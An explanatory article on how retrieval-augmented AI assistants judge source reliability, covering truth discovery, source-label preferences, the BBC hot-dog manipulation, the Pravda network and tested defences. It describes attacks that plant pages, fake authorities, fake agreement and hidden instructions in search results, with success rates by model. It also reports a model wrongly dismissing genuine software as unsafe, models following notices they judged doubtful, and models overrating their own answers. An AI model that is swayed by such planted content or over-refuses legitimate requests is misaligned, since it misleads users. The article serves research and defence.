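AI agents often answer questions through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents that match the question and a language model writes an answer from them. The search normally ranks documents by how well they match, regardless of who published them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple change, multiplying each document's match score by a reliability weight for its source.

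*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates such weights by truth discovery. Its system, RA-RAG, has a language model answer a set of test questions from each source separately. It discards answers that the source's documents don't support and groups those with the same meaning. It then takes a vote, scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer, and repeats the vote with the new weights. To answer a real question, the system uses only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. In a test with 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model processed by 99 percent and lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

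The researchers also built collections of nine sources in which some were right 90 percent of the time and others only 10 percent. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal vote | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

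Estimating reliability made no difference when nearly all the sources were good, but it helped a lot when most were bad. With seven bad sources, RA-RAG did as well as a version given each source's true reliability. But each bad source gave one of nine wrong answers at random, so the bad sources seldom agreed with one another. Seven sites giving the same false answer would be much harder to overcome. *LaunderBench* (2026) also points out that weighting by agreement can overcount copied evidence.

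Hwang and colleagues also tried their method on two politicians and a social media account that posts breaking news, using Google News articles to check their claims. The method estimated that 17.5, 53.9 and 66.0 percent of the claims were true; the actual figures were 16.5, 60.6 and 73.8 percent. The researchers expect it to work less well on specialised topics, where few other sources exist. It would also be slow to react if someone hacked a reliable account, because it estimates reliability in advance.

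Other systems combine agreement with further evidence. *MultiRAG* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) rates each piece of information by its agreement with other sources, its source's record and a language model's assessment of its authority. Removing these confidence ratings lowered F1 from 66.8 to 36.4 percent on data about books and from 78.6 to 45.4 percent on stocks. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the sources' records. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that credibility scores calculated from data chose sources 7.1 percent more accurately than hand-written rules.

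A language model reading the documents may also count copies as confirmation. In tests with invented people and news outlets, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that two models running on local computers accepted far more lies when three reports repeated them than when one did. Telling these models that the reports were reprints of a single wire story made no difference, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did take this into account. An agent that uses a smaller model would do better to remove the copies before the model reads them.

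### When the largest group is wrong

Truth discovery is hardest when many sources share the same errors. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested the 2009 methods, which she had helped design, on 13 AI agents instead of websites. Six ran on the language model Llama 3.2 and were right less than half the time on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Four ran on versions of Qwen 2.5 and were right 76 to 83 percent of the time.

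| Method | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Equal vote | 62.4% |
| 2009 method, copy detection only | 57.0% |
| 2009 method, accuracy and copy detection | 53.0% |
| Berti-Equille's method | 71.6% |

The older methods did worse than an equal vote. Methods that reward agreement tend to rate the Llama agents highly because those agents agree with one another. Looking for shared errors doesn't solve this, because once a group wins the vote, the method treats the group's errors as true and can't detect that its members share them.

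Berti-Equille instead divides one vote among all the agents that run on the same model, whether or not their answers seem correct. If the agents' models are unknown, her method can group agents that often give the same answer, and this worked equally well in this test. On 10,000 questions, the advantage over an equal vote was smaller, 70.7 percent compared with 67.4 percent.

This helps only if the largest group is less accurate than the rest. Berti-Equille repeated the MMLU test with many smaller selections of the agents. When the largest group was less accurate, her method beat an equal vote in 98 percent of the random selections. When the largest group was the most accurate, her method lost in 84 percent of them because it had discarded good votes. She tried two ways of telling these situations apart without knowing any correct answers, and neither worked.

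Knowing a few correct answers helped more than any of the voting methods. Berti-Equille could use 20 questions whose answers she knew to pick the agent that did best on them, and using that agent alone gave 80.5 percent correct answers. The potter's agent could try the same with pottery websites by first checking them against 20 facts the potter knows.

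## Which web pages AI assistants believe

The potter can't test every website against facts she knows before her assistant uses it. An assistant that answers from the web often encounters a site for the first time and has no accuracy score for it like the one Knowledge-Based Trust would calculate. The claims it accepts depend on how the search engine ranks pages and how a language model responds to them. An assistant "believes" a page only in the sense that its answer adopts the page's claim.

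### From the question to the answer

Suppose the potter asks which Portuguese clay supplier is the most reliable. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, describe how a typical search agent would proceed:

1. The language model writes one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of results. Each has an address, a title, a short summary (the snippet) and, where available, the text of the page.
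3. The model reads the results and either searches again or stops.
4. It writes an answer from what it has collected.

Search engines can judge the source at the second step, since they consider things like links and demote sites that break their spam rules. The model can also judge the source as it reads and writes, if it is given the address and learned something about the site in training, but the procedure doesn't require either judgement. In Chen and colleagues' tests, about 30 percent of the stored genuine results had only a snippet, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading, so the model couldn't examine those pages.

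The model also weighs the pages against what it learned in training, and some models seem to do this more than others. On average, GPT-5.4-mini searched 1.4 times per question and DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the GPT models rely more on their training. This may protect them from a false page about a common medicine, but it helps little in judging a clay supplier that hardly appeared in the training data.

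The wording of the question matters too. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compares how assistants respond when the user wants a claim checked and when the user already believes it. A model that accepts a false premise may search for pages that support it.

### Relevance and references

In an early experiment, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*) collected controversial questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and paragraphs from real websites that argued for yes or no. They gave a model one paragraph from each side, without naming the sources, and recorded which paragraph its answer agreed with. The models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models.

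Relevance to the question affected which text AI assistants believed much more than signs of credibility did. Adding a sentence at the start of a paragraph to say that the text was about the question made the assistants' answers agree with the paragraph substantially more often. Adding scientific references made no difference or even reduced agreement. So a clay supplier might have gained more by opening its page with "This page is about the most reliable clay supplier in Portugal" than by citing an independent test of its clay.

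The models received no web addresses or publication dates and were instructed to use only the text. They could not tell a health agency's paragraph from a sweetener company's unless the wording revealed the source. The experiment therefore shows how models of that time judged arguments, but not how they would have judged a named source.

### The same text under different names

Later experiments instead varied the name of the source and kept the text the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories, research papers or products that had essentially the same content but different sources. The larger models strongly preferred some sources over others, and their preferences were similar.

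Some of the preferences were sensible. Models chose a paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was health, but 19 percent when it was computer vision. Others depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name and 53 percent under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such preferences by inventing names that models favour.

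Another test used real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles most models chose, and articles with a right-leaning perspective were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. However, the models were choosing an article, not judging whether a statement was true.

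Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the source of a statement affects whether 13 open models favour it in *Whose Facts Win?* They took fictional people, buildings and companies from an existing dataset and altered their details to make 7,440 pairs of descriptions that differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth. Because everything was fictional, the models had nothing in training to compare it with. The researchers attributed each version to an invented source and measured how much this changed the models' probabilities. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts.

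Repetition overturned this order. When the social media version appeared twice and the government version once, all 13 models favoured the social media version:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two different users | 34 points |
| Twice, from the same user | 30 points |
| Once, with two users' names on it | 6 points |

Two witnesses moved the models very little unless the text itself appeared twice.

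A third study, *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), used live search results to test twelve models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. It compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Ten of the models favoured hotels on Booking.com, and half avoided those on Expedia.

These preferences often outweighed quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results where the agent chose only one, and one result met one fewer requirement than the other. When the weaker result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent typically chose the weaker one 68 percent of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2 percent of the time.

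Real results differ in more than their source labels, so the team also swapped the labels within pairs of results without changing the text. The table shows how much more often agents chose a result when it had the favoured label.

| What the agent was choosing | Median of twelve models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 40 points | 19.2 to 64.7 |
| Hotels | 12 points | 2.5 to 24.1 |
| Research papers | 14 points | 8.8 to 21.4 |

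If an agent always picks one of two products, a 40-point difference means it picks the favoured label 70 percent of the time. The smallest effects, for hotels, were not statistically significant in some models.

A preference for certain sites can be reasonable. Song and colleagues found that models tended to favour sites whose results met users' requirements well, and a site's good record is useful evidence when a listing leaves something out. But the 68 percent figure shows that agents relied on their preferences well beyond such cases, passing over better results even when the text in front of them showed the advantage.

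### The hot dog champion

A name is of little use to a model if the site is obscure. Germain's BBC article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes a test from February 2026 that took him 20 minutes. He wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and posted it on his personal website. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that the page gave results from a supposed contest in South Dakota and that his site gets little traffic. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating his claim to be a champion by the next day.

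Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone searches for this subject, so one page could easily dominate the results. The page was highly relevant and had almost no competition, and the models had presumably learned nothing in training that contradicted it. A single test can't show how often such tricks work, but this one didn't require technical skill or a respected website.

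In May, Google changed its spam policy to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as Search Engine Roundtable reported. A site that breaks the policy can lose its place in the search results. Google told the BBC that this was a clarification and that its approach had not changed. Germain replied in his follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), that his experiment had worked almost a year after Google described its efforts against AI spam. That same week, a search marketing specialist used the trick to get Google to describe him as good at building sandcastles.

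There are signs of improvement since then. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 38 percent drop in how often Google's AI summaries cited lists in which a company ranks itself first. Of the AI answers that did use such a list, 83 percent left out the company that wrote it. If a clay supplier publishes "The ten best clay suppliers in Portugal", the potter's assistant may now ignore the supplier's praise of itself but could still repeat the rest of the supplier's ranking.

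### False evidence and false agreement

Chen and colleagues measured how often this kind of manipulation works when the search engine has already returned the attacker's pages. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with invented ones promoting a particular product or service. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer recommended that product or service.

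| What the attacker planted | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to the model | 0.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% |
| A false snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page imitating an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

The models were much better at resisting hidden instructions than at judging evidence. The attacks' overall success rate ranged from zero against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated, to 31.4 percent against Gemini 3 Flash. In 15 percent of the failed attacks in the last row, the answer still moved at least 0.3 towards the attacker's goal on a scale from 0 to 1.

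With Gemini 3 Flash, false agreement succeeded 39 percent of the time when one planted page supported the claim, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating the same institutional page made little difference, which seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeating a table was enough to sway the models they tested. Those models were older and had to choose between two unfamiliar facts, whereas Gemini could search again and read other pages. A newer model may be harder to fool with exact copies, but one author can still easily write three differently worded pages.

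### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish false claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 web domains aimed at 49 countries. Its report, archived in the AI Incident Database, cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network collects its stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

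The Decoder describes a March 2025 test in which NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers. Meduza (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had already concluded that the network's main target was probably AI models rather than human readers. Targeting models this way became known as LLM grooming.

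In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of grooming in a small audit. They attributed the chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are topics that few reliable pages cover. When someone asks about such a topic, the search engine returns the network's pages because it finds little else.

Both audits could be right about the answers they collected. If a share *v* of an auditor's questions falls into data voids, the overall rate of repetition is

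*rate* = *v* × *rate in voids* + (1 − *v*) × *rate elsewhere*

A search for a famous false story usually brings up fact-checkers' articles, but a search for an obscure one may bring up only the sites that invented it. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims 70 percent of the time in these voids and 2 percent of the time elsewhere. An auditor who takes 45 percent of the test questions from voids will report a rate of 33 percent, while one who takes 5 percent from voids will report about 5 percent. An ordinary user can't tell from either figure how often the chatbot will repeat false claims to them, because that depends on what they ask.

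GDI's newer audit, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), focused on data voids by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. The table converts the published results into shares of all those answers.

| The answer | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
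|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim and flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |
| Total that repeated it | 70% | 71% |

An auditor's counting method therefore matters as much as the choice of questions. The models look equally bad if every repetition counts, but Claude does much better if only the third row counts. Chance also affects the results. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from a plain yes to saying there was no evidence.

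The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front group under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, another 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent rebutted them. Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots would give users content from sanctioned Russian state media. Most did, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), though a chatbot can provide such content without endorsing it.

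Grooming could also work through training, without any search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and other signs that models had taken in such material. This makes the route plausible but doesn't show how much those pages change a model's answers.

Information gaps and manipulation are compatible explanations for the references, although Alyukov and colleagues attribute them in their subtitle to "information gaps, not manipulation". Germain manipulated ChatGPT by finding an information gap and filling it. A propagandist can also create a gap by inventing an event, because news organisations rarely report that something did not happen. For example, GDI says mainstream outlets didn't cover Russia capturing Volnoye because Russia hadn't captured it.

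An assistant can sometimes draw a conclusion from that silence. If independent monitors would report 95 percent of real captures and never report an invented one, their silence divides the odds that a capture is real by 20. Claude came close to this reasoning in one answer, where it noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. Silence is much weaker evidence in the question about clay suppliers, because hardly anyone would write about a good supplier either.

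### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to show the model where each page came from. Schuster and colleagues found that attributing a statement to a government agency, rather than giving no source, raised its probability by about 30 points with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. When Song and colleagues restored the sources they had hidden in their search results, the advantage of favoured sites rose by 5.8 points and the score of disfavoured ones fell by 5.9. Models use this information, but neither study shows that it makes their answers more accurate. The first used fictional facts, and in the second the agents often chose worse results from favoured sites.

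Telling a model to ignore the source doesn't work well. Khan and colleagues told models not to be biased, which had little effect on their choice of news and sometimes strengthened the preference. Song and colleagues told agents that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices, which changed the favoured shop's share by no more than 1.3 points. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap lowered the favoured shop's share by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one assumption with another. The team also added the same suitable price to both listings so that the agents had less to assume, which cut the favoured shop's share by 3 to 28 points.

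Another approach is to require independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues prompted three models to examine sources, cross-check claims and look for signs of injected instructions. They also tested the standard set-up of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Cautious prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
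| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but it combined several instructions, so the benefit of cross-checking alone is unknown. Counting sources is also a poor test of independence, because an attacker can supply three. Chen and colleagues recommend, but did not test, software that traces where each page got its information. Having a model review its own answer is not enough either. After successful attacks on technology questions, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate auditor rated the same answers at 0.30.

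Asking a model for a judgement before it acts seems to work better. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on false notices, which might, for example, give a new bank account for a supplier. The models carried out harmful actions 15 percentage points more often when they didn't first have to rate how credible a notice was. But methods that made the ratings more accurate didn't consistently make the actions safer, so a model may recognise that a notice is doubtful and follow it anyway.

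Training can change how a model treats conflicting documents. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 conflicting pairs. When one version of a fact appeared twice, the copy learned to give the probabilities that the original model gave when each version appeared once. They combined this with a prompt about credibility and tested it on types of source that the training had not included:

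| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a government source over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Shift when the unattributed version appears twice | 45.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Preference for a government source over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Shift when the social media version appears twice | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |

Before training, the shifts caused by repetition were larger than the model's preferences, so repetition overrode them. After training, the shifts were smaller than the preferences. This is the largest improvement in any of these tests, but the test used one small model reading neat tables, and the attacker's text was an exact copy. Three pages making the same claim in different words might still mislead the model.

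Song and colleagues found that training can also create the problem. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products from shops with invented names. When one shop had the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time when the products were equally good. They showed almost no preference when each shop had the better product in half the examples. Balanced training also reduced an existing preference for Amazon from 54 to 63 percent down to about 50 percent. Good shops do have better products more often, so a developer who wants a model to judge products by their descriptions would have to balance the examples deliberately.

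An assistant that resists false pages may also reject genuine software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in Chen and colleagues' main test, but in eight of ten questions about OpenClaw skills, with no false pages planted, it dismissed OpenClaw or the skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but when the researchers planted three false pages about an invented skill, it always gave the command to install the skill.

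With an exclusion list, the model doesn't have to judge the listed sites itself. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to leave out of its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34, too few to show an effect either way. A list also can't include a site created yesterday, such as a page ranking Portugal's clay suppliers. If that is the only page the potter's assistant finds, the assistant can at least tell her who wrote it and that it found no other source to confirm it.
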